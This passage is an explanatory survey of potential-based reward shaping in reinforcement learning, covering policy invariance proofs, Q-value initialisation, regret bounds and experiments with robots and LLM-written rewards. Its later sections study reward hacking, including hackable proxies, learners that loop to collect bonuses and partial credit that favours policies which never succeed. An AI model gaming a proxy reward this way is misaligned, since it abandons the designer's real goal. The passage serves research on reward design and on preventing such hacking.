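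Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted to spare the adviser from thinking in potentials at all. If an expert gives the same action a potential of 1 in two neighbouring states, the difference between them is zero (without discounting) and the advice disappears. They proposed to start from any reward the expert cares to give, R†, and to have the learner train a second value function, Φ, on the negative of it. Once Φ has settled, its Bellman equation says that on average

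Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

and moving the terms around gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a). The shaping reward has the form of a difference in potentials, yet on average it equals the expert's reward. They also claimed that the optimal policy was safe. By their derivation, the learner only had to correct for Φ₀, the potential at the start of training, and if Φ₀ was zero there was nothing to correct.

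The test results looked good. On the 20 by 20 grid where a plain bonus had trapped the learner in a loop, the learner learned faster with the same advice in the new form than with no advice. In the cart-pole task, which involves balancing a pole on a moving cart, the new method reliably reached the optimal policy after 30 attempts and beat the four alternatives. The researchers had tuned the discount factor separately for each method, but the new method also did best when all the methods used the same discount factor.

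However, the two claims conflict. If the shaping reward equals R† on average, the learner maximises the task reward plus R† in the long run, and R† can be anything. The necessity half of the 1999 theorem implies that such an addition cannot be safe in every task.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) identified the error. The shaping rewards from time t onwards sum to −Φₜ(s, a), where Φₜ is the potential at that time. The correction with Φ₀ is valid only for the first state and action the learner ever visits. Since Φ moves away from zero as it incorporates the advice, starting it at zero does not preserve the guarantee.

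Behboudian and colleagues confirmed this on a grid of four squares with an expert that rewarded every move away from the goal. A learner using the 2015 method never settled on the optimal policy, even when it explored more. The original experiments had not exposed the problem because they used only good advice. When the learner added the current potential Φₜ each time it chose an action, it found the optimal policy despite the bad expert.

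The corrected method failed at its original purpose. Even with a good expert, it learned more slowly than a learner with no advice. Positive advice keeps pushing Φ further below zero, and the learner's Q-values lag behind. Suppose an advised action had a potential of −1 when the learner last updated its Q-value, leaving that Q-value 1 point above the original. If the potential has since fallen to −3, the correction subtracts 3 points, and the action looks 2 points worse than it is.

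Their alternative, *policy invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The learner trains Q on the task reward only and trains Φ separately on the negative of the advice. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after every attempt until it reaches 0. The advice then has no influence, and the learner acts on its estimates of the original task. The guarantee comes from removing the advice, so it doesn't require potentials to cancel.

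On the four-square grid, PIES found the optimal policy with the bad expert and learned slightly faster than an unadvised learner with the good one. It also learned faster on the 20 by 20 grid (50 runs) and in cart-pole (30 runs), but those tests used only good advice. The choice of C also favored PIES. On the small grid, the experimenters set C to 50 for good advice and 5 for bad, so helpful advice lasted ten times as long as harmful advice. Someone who does not know the quality of the advice beforehand cannot choose C this way, and risks either prolonging the damage from bad advice or fading out good advice too soon.

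### Learning in finite time

Even when every condition holds, the theorem covers only which policies are optimal, not how quickly a learner finds one. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments show how much can change during training. They used PPO to train a learner to cross a 9 by 9 grid through the single gap in a line of lava. The learner saw only a small patch of the grid around it. The guarantee still applies, because the shaping rewards cancel on every path regardless of what the learner can see. One of their potentials was the negative of the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start.

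Lava ends the attempt, so its potential must be zero, like the goal's, to protect the optimal policy. Halfway across, where the potential is about −0.5, a step into the lava immediately earns about 0.5 points, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Both endings give the same total shaping reward over a whole attempt, so dying never becomes the best policy. But early in training the learner has not yet found that out, and this potential more than doubled the deaths in lava during that period.

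In a similar task with a wall in place of the lava and a view of 5 by 5 squares, some learners with a potential based on the shortest path got stuck in loops and never learned the task. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected the small bonus that discounting gives for standing still when potentials are negative. They raised all the potentials except those of the end states by 1, which turned the bonus into a small penalty, but the loops remained. The bonus was therefore not the sole cause, and the failure is still unexplained. The limited view may play a part, because the value network has to learn values shifted by a potential that depends on the learner's position in the whole grid, and the view doesn't always reveal that position.

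When several agents learn together, what they explore early in training can determine the final result. Devlin and Kudenko ran a version of the two-player game in which the safe branch paid 5 points and play returned to the start after each round. Without shaping, the players learned the best joint policy, worth 10 points, less than 10% of the time and otherwise learned to take the safe branch. With random potentials that never stopped changing, they learned the best policy more often, even though the potentials contained no useful information. The shaping left the equilibria unchanged, but the random rewards changed what the players explored and therefore which equilibrium they reached.

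## How much does shaping speed up learning?

Potential-based shaping does not change which policies are optimal, so any benefit has to come during training. The learner may need fewer moves to find a good policy (better *sample efficiency*), or repeated training runs may produce more similar results. The size of the benefit depends on how well the potential fits the task and on the learner's initial estimates.

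### The ideal potential and the 1999 experiments

Learning is easiest when each state's potential equals its optimal value, V*(s). The average shaped reward for an action is then

E[R + γV*(s′)] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

which is the action's advantage under the optimal policy. The best action earns 0 on average and every worse action earns less. In the corridor, the potentials would be 97, 98, 99 and 100, with 0 at the goal. A step right from square 2 earns −1 + 99 − 98 = 0, and a step left earns −1 + 97 − 98 = −2. The learner no longer has to trace a late reward back to early moves, because each move's own reward shows whether it was a mistake.

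A designer who knows V* has already solved the task, so Klassen suggests approximating V*. Ng and colleagues gave methods for doing this from distances and from subgoals.

Their first test used a square grid with the start and goal in opposite corners, a cost of 1 point per step and no discounting. A move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. From most squares, two directions lead closer to the goal and two lead away, so the random moves cancel on average and each attempt to get closer gains about 0.8 squares. This gives an estimate of the optimal value:

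Φ₀(s) = −(Manhattan distance to the goal) / 0.8

The Manhattan distance is the number of rows plus the number of columns still to cross. At a distance of 10, the potential is −12.5, equal to the penalty for about 12.5 moves. Ng and colleagues also tested half this potential. The table gives the average reward these rules produce on most squares.

| Potential | Attempt to move closer | Attempt to move away |
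|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5Φ₀ | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Φ₀ | 0 | −2 |

At full strength, the rewards match those of the ideal potential. Halving the strength halves the reward gap between a good move and a bad one, but the good move still gets the higher reward.

In the second test, the learner had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The state recorded which flags it had already collected, and the potential counted completed subgoals:

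Φ₀(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

Here n is the number of subgoals completed and t is the estimated number of steps needed to reach the goal. The 0.5 comes from assuming that the learner is halfway to its next subgoal. If t is 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag, so the learner gets 8 extra points for each flag and none for moves in between. Ng and colleagues compared this potential with a more finely tuned one and with no shaping. Klassen concludes from both tests that thinking in potentials can help designers find useful shaping rewards in practice.

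### Shaping as a set of starting estimates

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a designer can get the same effect without adding any reward. The proof concerns Q-learning, which differs from the update rule used earlier for the corridor only in taking the highest Q-value in the next state:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

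One learner receives shaping rewards and starts with estimates Q₀(s, a). A second learner receives only the task's rewards but starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Suppose both go through the same moves, and up to some point their estimates have changed by the same amounts, D(s, a). This is true at the start, when D is zero everywhere. On the next move, the first learner's bracket is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max [Q₀(s′, a′) + D(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − D(s, a)

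and the second learner's is

r + γ max [Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) + D(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − D(s, a)

Φ(s′) can come outside the maximum, as in the Bellman proof, so the two brackets are equal. The changes therefore stay equal after this move and, by the same argument, after every later one.

For example, in the corridor with Klassen's potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, both learners step from square 2 to square 3 with α = 0.5. The shaped learner's estimates start at 0. Its reward is −1 + 3 = 2, so its estimate for square 2 rises from 0 to 1. The other learner's estimates start at 3 for square 2 and 6 for square 3. The bracketed term in its update is −1 + 6 − 3 = 2, so its estimate for square 2 also rises by 1, from 3 to 4.

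The two learners also explore in the same way if their choices depend only on the differences between Q-values within a state, because the second learner's Q-values in a state s are all higher by the same amount, Φ(s). Wiewiora points out that almost all common rules for choosing actions depend only on these differences, including picking the action with the highest Q-value, doing so except for an occasional random move (ε-greedy), and softmax, which gives actions with higher Q-values a higher probability.

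Shaping acts as a first guess at the values, and a poor guess can make exploration very slow. In a task where the aim is to reach a goal quickly, the time a learner needs to first find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if its estimates start too low. If they start too high and moves have predictable results, the time grows only polynomially. High estimates help because whatever the learner tries turns out worse than estimated, so it switches to other actions. With low estimates, it may keep choosing the first action that turns out better than estimated.

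For a task with a small table of states, Wiewiora recommends setting the initial Q-values to Φ and leaving out the shaping rewards. Shaping may still be useful with continuous states, where there is no table to fill in. Wiewiora proves the equivalence only for Q-learning but states that it extends to Sarsa and other temporal-difference methods, which correct each estimate towards a later one. The equivalence does not hold for potentials that change during training, and the proof does not cover methods such as PPO, which adjust the policy's probabilities directly.

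### Why even the ideal potential can fail

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gave a learner the ideal potential, Φ = V*, on a 25 by 25 grid where the only reward was at the goal. The learner failed to converge within 100,000 training steps when all its Q-values started at 1 or at −1. When they started at 0, it converged quickly but took much longer to become stable. The best starting value was very close to zero. The paper reports it as 0.01, but its argument implies a value slightly below zero, so that the first good action immediately stands out from the untried ones.

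Wiewiora's equivalence explains the failures. A learner with Φ = V* and initial Q-values of −1 behaves like an unshaped learner whose value estimates start 1 point too low in every state. If reaching the goal earns 1 point, that error equals the whole reward.

Müller and Kudenko derived a simple rule from the first correction a learner makes. If all estimates start at Q₀, an action's estimate rises when

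shaped reward > (1 − γ)Q₀

and falls when the shaped reward is smaller. A useful potential should put moves to higher potentials above this threshold and all other moves below it. The designer can arrange this without touching the Q-values by adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state except the end states. This changes the reward for each move between those states by b, and the right choice is b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, where r is the task's usual reward for a step. With γ at 0.95, Q₀ at 1 and no reward for ordinary steps, b is 0.05 and every potential falls by 1, which exactly offsets the initial Q-values.

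Grid tests used three initial Q-values, a reward only at the goal and a potential based on the true distance. Learners reached the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only when the potential's offset, b, matched the initial Q-value, Q₀. Every other offset also preserved the optimal policy, but learners using those offsets did not find it within that limit.

The correction causes a problem when the agent loses 1 point per step. With Q₀ at 0, b is 1 and the potentials have to fall by 20. End states must keep a potential of zero, so ending an attempt anywhere now gives a reward of about 20 points, even if the time limit ends it. In some of the five runs, the agent kept returning to a square where an earlier attempt had been cut off, and it never learned the task. In others, it learned the task very quickly.

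Multiplying the potential by a larger number doesn't solve the problem. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and other steps give 0, the potentials must stay within a range of 1, or reaching the goal may look worse than expected. Discounting also penalises small improvements: from a state with a positive potential Φ(s), any improvement smaller than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ gets a negative shaping reward. With γ at 0.95 and a potential of 0.8, the learner has to improve the potential by more than 0.042 to get a positive shaping reward. Müller and Kudenko therefore used 32 raised to the power of the original potential. With a correct offset, any improvement above about 0.015 on the original scale then gets a positive reward, whatever the starting state.

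The offset also mattered for neural networks, which have no single initial Q-value. In Mountain Car, a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley and loses 1 point per step. With speed as the potential, learners solved the task reliably over ten runs only when the offset was b = 0 or b = 1, and b = 1 gave the best policies, as the theory predicts. In a cart-pole task that gave 1 point per step, learners with an offset of zero or below did better than unshaped ones, while those with a positive offset scored close to zero.

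### How far ahead the learner has to look

Laud (2004) gives a different account of the benefit in the dissertation *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Laud argues that shaping speeds up learning by shortening the *reward horizon*, the delay between taking an action and being able to estimate its value accurately. In a corridor with a reward only at the goal, the first move's value becomes apparent four moves later.

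The shortest possible horizon is one step, and Laud shows that a reward called *opportunity value* always achieves it. Opportunity value is how much better it is to be in the state an action leads to than in the state it started from. In the undiscounted corridor, a step from square 2 to square 3 has an opportunity value of 99 − 98 = 1, the same as the shaping reward from the ideal potential. Designers rarely know the opportunity value exactly, so Laud proposes approximating it with subgoals or learning a potential or progress estimator during training. In experiments on a grid with random outcomes and a simulated two-legged walker, shorter horizons led to faster learning, as the theory predicted.

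A learner with a horizon of one could ignore all later rewards. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) describes work by Westenbroek and colleagues that came close to this on real robots. Westenbroek's team trained with a discount factor of zero, so only the next reward counted, and used shaping to supply the long-term information. When the value estimate behind the shaping was too inaccurate, they had to raise the discount factor.

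### A bound on the number of attempts

The reward horizon concerns delay, but a learner also wastes time exploring states irrelevant to the task. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, proved that a rough estimate of the optimal values can reduce this waste. Their method uses the estimate to change how the learner explores and to limit its value estimates, rather than adding differences in potential to the reward as in the 1999 theorem.

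The analysis assumes that each attempt has at most H steps, that the reward for a step is known and lies between 0 and 1, and that no state can occur at two different times in an attempt. The designer supplies an estimate Ṽ(s) for every state, and the true optimal value must never exceed β times this estimate, where β is at least 1. A smaller β means a tighter limit on the true values.

Gupta and colleagues modified UCBVI, an algorithm that learns a model of the task and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. They made the bonus proportional to the estimate Ṽ, so the learner explores less in states that cannot be worth much. They also capped the learner's own value estimate at βṼ(s). Suppose the best route from a junction is worth 10 points, and a side passage has a Ṽ of 4 and gives no reward on entry. With β at 1.5, the learner can value the passage at no more than 6, so after a few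 tries it stops entering and never explores what lies beyond. With β at 3, the cap is 12, and the learner may have to search the whole passage.

Their main result limits the *regret*, which is the total value lost over T attempts because the learner did not yet follow the optimal policy. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the leading term is

H × β × (highest Ṽ) × √(remaining states × actions × T)

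The remaining states are those that the estimates cannot rule out. A second term accounts for learning which entrances to avoid, and it grows only with the logarithm of T. This term is larger when there are many such entrances or when the estimates rule them out only narrowly.

If shaping rules out half of the states, the leading term of the bound gives the same average loss after half as many attempts. Shaping also replaces the H² in the bound for ordinary UCBVI with H × β × (highest Ṽ). In a task with 100 steps per attempt, a total return of at most 1, and β at 1.5, this factor would fall from 10,000 to 150. The bounds are upper limits on the loss, so they do not show that a real learner would improve by as much.

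Maze simulations supported the general picture. Shaping sped up learning a lot when the learner started between two corridors and the estimates ruled out the wrong one. It helped much less in a single corridor, where the learner had only one way to go. Estimates with β at 1.2 or 1.5 gave similar results, while a very large β slowed learning. But Gupta and colleagues made these estimates by randomly rescaling the true optimal values, which a designer would not normally have.

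### Evidence from simulated robots

Gupta and colleagues say that practitioners rarely use potential-based rewards and usually prefer hand-designed ones that may change the task. Jeon and colleagues compared the two approaches by training a simulated humanoid robot to run at a commanded speed, controlling ten leg joints with PPO. One group of learners received only baseline rewards, mainly for matching the commanded speed and turning rate. A second group also received direct rewards for an upright body, a height of 0.60 metres and well-aligned legs. The third group received the same three measures as potentials, so only changes in them affected the reward.

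All three groups, with ten runs each, reached similar performance within 1,000 rounds of training. The potential-based version learned slightly faster and finished with a slightly higher baseline return, an improvement that Jeon and colleagues call marginal. The baseline already gave feedback at every step, so shaping probably helped less than it would in a task with sparse reward.

The more useful difference was in reliability. The variance between runs was 0.946 with potentials, 1.905 with direct rewards and 2.025 with the baseline alone. When the researchers varied the weight of each added reward from a tenth to ten times its normal value, the potential-based learners were far less affected. Direct rewards also shifted the robot's behaviour towards their own targets, so that it ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, compared with 0.639 metres with potentials.

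The potential-based rewards in this test did not fully meet the conditions of the 1999 theorem. Jeon and colleagues discounted future rewards at γ = 0.99 but left γ out of the shaping formula because training was more stable without it. This added 0.01 × Φ(s′) to the correct shaping reward at each step, so the learner still received a direct reward for good posture at one hundredth of the potential's strength.

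Shaping can speed up learning more when a robot gets no reward until it succeeds. Müller and Kudenko tested their 2026 method on seven simulated tasks of this kind. The method uses a vision-language model to compare pairs of images and supply the potential. In four Meta-World tasks, a robot arm had to press a button or open a window, drawer or door. The other three tasks, from Franka Kitchen, involved a microwave, a light switch and a stove burner among distracting objects. Müller and Kudenko ran each method five times per task.

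The models were small, with 16 billion parameters for Meta-World and 8 billion for the kitchen, and their judgements were often wrong. On 10,000 ordered pairs of images per task, accuracy ranged from 47.7% for the drawer to 75.3% for the microwave. Always choosing the same position would score 49.5%. The Meta-World model chose the second image in at least 80% of comparisons, whichever image that was.

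Even so, shaping improved on the sparse reward in all seven tasks. In the button and window tasks, every shaped run moved quickly towards the optimal policy within 200,000 steps, while many unshaped runs never reached the goal. On the button task, shaping even beat a hand-designed reward, although only 59.4% of the labels were correct. The gain was slight on the drawer and door tasks, where the labels were no better than chance. Performance on the kitchen tasks also improved, but more slowly and less reliably.

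Müller and Kudenko also added the learned score directly to the sparse reward, without taking differences. This worked about as well as shaping on the window and microwave tasks but interfered with learning on the button, burner and light-switch tasks, because wrong labels now changed the learning objective.

To isolate the effect of label quality, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with an artificial judge whose accuracy they could set, and trained 20 learners on the door task at each accuracy level. Shaping clearly helped at 60% accuracy and above. When most labels were wrong, shaped learners did worse than unshaped ones early in training but overtook them later, even when every label was wrong. Müller and Kudenko suggest that a misleading potential may still make a learner explore more widely than it would with no feedback.

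A language model can also write the potential as a program, so the model doesn't have to be consulted throughout training. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o divided each robot task into subtasks and wrote code to measure overall progress. On two long tasks, the success rate rose to nearly 100%, compared with less than 15% for other methods. Shaping may not account for all of this gain, because the learner also received a description of its current subtask. But the learner improved much faster than one trained with a rival method that also supplied subtask descriptions, which suggests the progress reward helped.

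## When does an added criterion change the objective?

The proof by cancellation gives designers a test they can apply on paper. They add up the extra rewards over a whole attempt, applying the task's discount factor if it has one. If the total depends on anything besides the start state, such as the route, the length of the attempt or how it ended, the objective may have changed.

### Five kinds of added reward

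| Added reward | Total over an attempt, without discounting | What the total depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | −Φ(start state) | Only the start state |
| One-time bonus b for a milestone | b or 0 | Whether the learner reached the milestone |
| Bonus k for every step | k × number of steps | The length of the attempt |
| Bonus b for success only | b or 0 | Whether the attempt succeeded |
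| Rubric score that is itself the goal | Nothing to add up | The test does not apply |

Potential-based shaping passes as long as the final state has a potential of zero.

A milestone bonus can change the best policy, depending on where the milestone lies relative to the learner's starting point. Suppose square 2 of the corridor carries a one-time bonus of 5 points and the learner starts on square 3. Going directly to the goal earns −1 + 100 = 99. Stepping back to square 2 first takes two extra moves but collects the bonus, for a return of 102, so the detour becomes the best policy. If the learner starts on square 1, every route to the goal crosses square 2, so the bonus adds 5 points to every successful attempt and does no harm. A designer who wants the early feedback without the detour can turn the bonus into a potential, as with the numbered flags, so that the last move subtracts the 5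 points.

A bonus for every step is harmless only where the learner cannot affect the length of the attempt.

A criterion can fail the test without changing how policies rank, as the bonus for success shows. If the only reward is 1 for success, adding 0.5 for each success multiplies every policy's return by 1.5 and leaves their order unchanged. The order can change if the bonus also depends on the quality of the success. Suppose a correct program scores 1, or 1.2 if it is also short. A policy that writes long programs and gets 90% of them right averages 0.9. One that writes short programs and gets 80% right averages 0.96, so training would favour it even though it solves fewer problems.

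A rubric score can also be the entire reward, as when a judge marks an essay against ten criteria and no other measure of success exists. Changing the rubric then changes the task, because there is no separate task reward to preserve. The designer has to ask whether a higher score means a better essay, and can't find out by adding up rewards.

### Partial credit and the reliable failure

Giving failures partial credit can favor a policy that never completes the task, even when every success outscores every failure, because training raises a policy's average score. Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure scores up to 0.6 for the progress it made, as in some methods for training agents. A policy that always fails with a score of 0.6 then has a higher average than one that succeeds half the time and otherwise scores 0, which averages 0.5.

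Lowering the cap on partial credit reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If success earns a reward of 1, a policy that always earns partial credit c beats one that succeeds with probability p and otherwise earns nothing, as long as c is larger than p. With a cap of 0.1, a policy that always earns the maximum partial credit still beats one that succeeds in 5% of attempts. p is small on hard tasks, where designers most want to give partial credit.

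A policy that succeeds every time, if one exists, earns 1 and remains the best. Training may never find it, however, because a learner that succeeds half the time can raise its score by switching to a policy that always fails but earns 0.6. Potential-based shaping would avoid this by giving the learner the 0.6 as it made progress and taking it back when the attempt ended, whatever the result.

### What different reward changes preserve

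The example depends on the difference between ranking single attempts and ranking policies, whose results are uncertain. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) examined this difference in general in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, which studies programs that infer a reward from human data, where several rewards may fit equally well. For a fixed environment with discounting and finitely many states, they worked out which changes to the reward leave various quantities the same.

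| What stays the same | Reward changes that preserve it |
|---|---|
| The exact return of every attempt | Potential-based shaping with a potential of 0 in every start state |
| The ranking of all gambles between attempts | Potential-based shaping with the same potential in every start state, and multiplying the whole reward by a positive number |
| The ranking of single attempts | At least the changes that preserve the ranking of gambles |
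| The set of optimal policies | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |

(Changing the reward for moves that no attempt can reach also preserves the returns and both rankings.)

When outcomes are uncertain, choosing a policy means choosing a gamble, which is a set of possible attempts with a probability for each. Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns 0. Raising the credit for a near miss from 0.1 to 0.6 keeps single attempts in the same order but changes the order of some gambles. An even chance of success or failure is worth 0.5 on average, so it ranks above a guaranteed near miss before the change and below it afterward.

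This matters when people train a reward from comparisons. If a judge always ranks success above a near miss, and a near miss above nothing, the rankings don't show whether the near miss is worth 0.6 or 0.01. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues found that error-free rankings are therefore not enough to find the optimal policy in uncertain environments. A judge who makes mistakes can be more informative. If mistakes become more common, in a known way, as two attempts get closer in value, the error rate indicates how far apart the attempts are.

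Preserving only the optimal policies allows the widest range of changes, but to use that freedom, a designer must know which actions are optimal, which means having already solved the task. Some of these changes also depend on the details of one environment. Suppose a button opens a red or a green room with equal probability, and the designer adds 5 points for red and subtracts 5 for green. The average change is zero, so the best policy stays the same. If the learner later works in a building where the button opens the red room nine times in ten, each press adds 4 points on average. The paper proves that wherever the probabilities differ between the two environments, changes of this kind can produce any average reward.

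### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

A rubric that stands in for something the designer cannot measure directly is a *proxy* for the true objective. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) called a proxy *unhackable* if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. A proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. An unhackable proxy may still score two policies equally when the true reward ranks one higher.

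The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which the owner values twice as much. Equal weights can fail too. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 points to the owner, a proxy that gives 1 point for each room ranks the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5 points, above the kitchen alone, worth 3. A rubric with missing items or equal weights carries the same risks.

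Even the two-room proxy fails once the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic as well. This policy is worth 1.5 points to the owner on average but only 0.5 on the proxy. Cleaning just the attic is worth 1 point on both, so it is worse for the owner but scores higher on the proxy.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The partial-credit example shows the idea behind part of their argument. The cautious policy has a true return of 0 and a proxy return of 0.6. A mixture that succeeds every time with probability 0.3 and earns nothing otherwise has a return of 0.3 on both, so it is better on the true reward but worse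 on the proxy. Whenever a policy's positions on the true and proxy scales differ, some mixture falls between them, and the two rewards rank that mixture and the policy in opposite orders.

The proof still works when only nearly optimal or only nearly deterministic policies are considered, because both sets contain enough random variation. For any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. The robot that simply chooses among the eight combinations of rooms is an example of this finite case.

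Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict, because it counts a disagreement even if training would never reach the policies involved, and a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice. They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend using them to train a policy that people then check before deployment.

In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), reward hacking occurs when the proxy correlates with the true reward under the starting policy, but the optimised policy has a lower true return than the starting one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict. If a model succeeds half the time and training turns it into the cautious policy, its true return falls from 0.5 to 0, which is hacking if the proxy met the correlation condition. If the model never succeeded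 before training, its true return has not fallen, so the same result would not be hacking.

### Rewards written by a language model

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* tests what happens when designers add criteria without a guarantee of policy invariance. In the main experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a task description and wrote a reward function in Python, and PPO then trained a learner on it. The paper states that these functions need not have the potential-based form.

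The tests covered nine grid tasks and four simulated robot tasks, usually with ten runs each. The language model wrote the function once in the "one-shot" version and could revise it up to three times in the "refined" version. Before each revision, a learner trained on the current function for 500 attempts, and a program checked for signs of trouble. One of its warnings appeared if the average shaped reward was above 0.5 while the success rate was below 20%, which can indicate that the learner is collecting bonuses without doing the task. The table gives final success rates for four of the grid tasks.

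| Task | No shaping | One-shot | Refined | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

In DoorKey, the learner must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Every successful attempt passes through the same milestones, so one-time bonuses for reaching them can guide the learner without drawing it off the route. One generated reward function gave 0.02 for every step forward, so 50 steps added up to a full point. The learner walked in circles and succeeded in only about 5% of attempts. FourRooms has no intermediate milestone, and every form of shaping lowered the success rate there. The success rates alone do not show whether the added rewards changed the best policy or only slowed learning.

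Refinement worked partly because the prompt listed common mistakes. When the language model received only the success rate and average reward, KeyCorridor success fell to 11.5%. When it received a fixed list of mistakes to avoid but no warnings about the current function, success reached 70.7%. In a stricter comparison, the one-shot version received the same list and description of the programming interface. Across three language models and two tasks, none of the six differences between one-shot and refined rewards remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Good advice at the start may therefore account for much of the benefit.

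### Reasons to change the reward on purpose

Policy invariance means that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but a limited learner may never reach that policy. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argued in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that such a learner can do better on the designer's goal by pursuing a different goal.

In one experiment by Sorg and colleagues, a simulated bird looked for worms in three dead-end corridors. The designer's goal was the number of worms eaten. Finding the next worm could require planning 8 moves ahead, and a bird that planned fewer moves ahead often saw no difference between its options and moved at random. Sorg and colleagues added a reward for actions the bird had not recently taken in the same place, which made it search systematically. The added reward helped at intermediate planning depths, sometimes as much as planning two more moves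 ahead would have. It did not help a bird that could plan 8 moves ahead, or one that could not plan at all.

The effect was larger when the bird could not see a worm before reaching it. Rewarded only for eating, the bird ate about one worm in 116,000 moves, far fewer than a bird that moved at random. The best reward the researchers found gave nearly seven times as much weight to novelty as to eating, and with it the bird ate a worm about every 13 moves. A bird that could also remember which places it had checked ate one about every 9 moves. Unlike ordinary shaping, the novelty reward was useful permanently, because the worms kept moving and a bird without memory had to keep exploring.

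The argument depends on using the designer's goal to choose the reward. Sorg and colleagues did this by simulating many candidates and counting the worms eaten. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues later called such results weak mitigation because they establish only that a helpful reward exists. Finding such a reward also takes work, and Sorg, Singh and Lewis noted in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* that existing methods did not use what the agent learned during its lifetime.

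Another reason to keep partial credit is that partial progress may be useful in itself. A program that fixes four bugs out of five may help the user even if it fails the full set of tests. The credit is then part of the objective, and the designer must decide its size. A credit of 0.6 is right if the user would be indifferent between a guaranteed near miss and a gamble with a 60% chance of full success and otherwise nothing.

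In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used the same kind of comparison to check published rewards. Suppose a completed trip scores 10 points, a crash halfway scores −90 and staying parked scores 0. Driving and staying parked have the same expected score when 90% of trips succeed and the rest crash, since 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0. The reward therefore favours driving even if almost one trip in ten ends in a crash.

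They reviewed 19 papers and judged that at least 13 used shaping, for example by rewarding a car for staying near the centre of its lane or penalising it for changing lanes. They examined 10 papers closely, including 8 of those 13. None of the 8 separated the shaping rewards from the true reward or discussed policy invariance. For 9 of the 10 papers, they could estimate the returns of a car that stayed parked and a car that crashed halfway. In 7 of those 9, the crashed car earned more than the parked one. By their rough estimate, none of the 9 reward functions required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, although one of the papers concerned a racing game.

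A designer might defend a small crash penalty by arguing that a large one could teach an unskilled learner never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or using a small penalty early in training and raising it to its true value as the learner improves. They recommend that researchers define the true reward separately from the training reward and report the return under each. This advice is compatible with training on a different reward, because Sorg and colleagues needed a separate count of worms to choose theirs. Designers in the driving papers often had no such measure in the reward itself. All 8 research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the learner behaved acceptably.

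### Another operation with the same name

Papers on language models often use "reward shaping" more loosely. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) applies the term to any change to the base reward that speeds up learning or encourages desired behaviour without "substantially" altering the optimal policy. This condition is much weaker than policy invariance. The survey also warns that each added component gives the model something new to exploit.

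*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses "reward shaping" to mean a change to the whole score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on scores from a *reward model* that has learned from human preferences. The paper's method subtracts a reference response's score from each response's score and passes the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at 0 and 1. A response that scores the same as the reference gets 0.5, one that scores 2 points higher gets 0.88, and one that scores 4 points higher gets 0.98.

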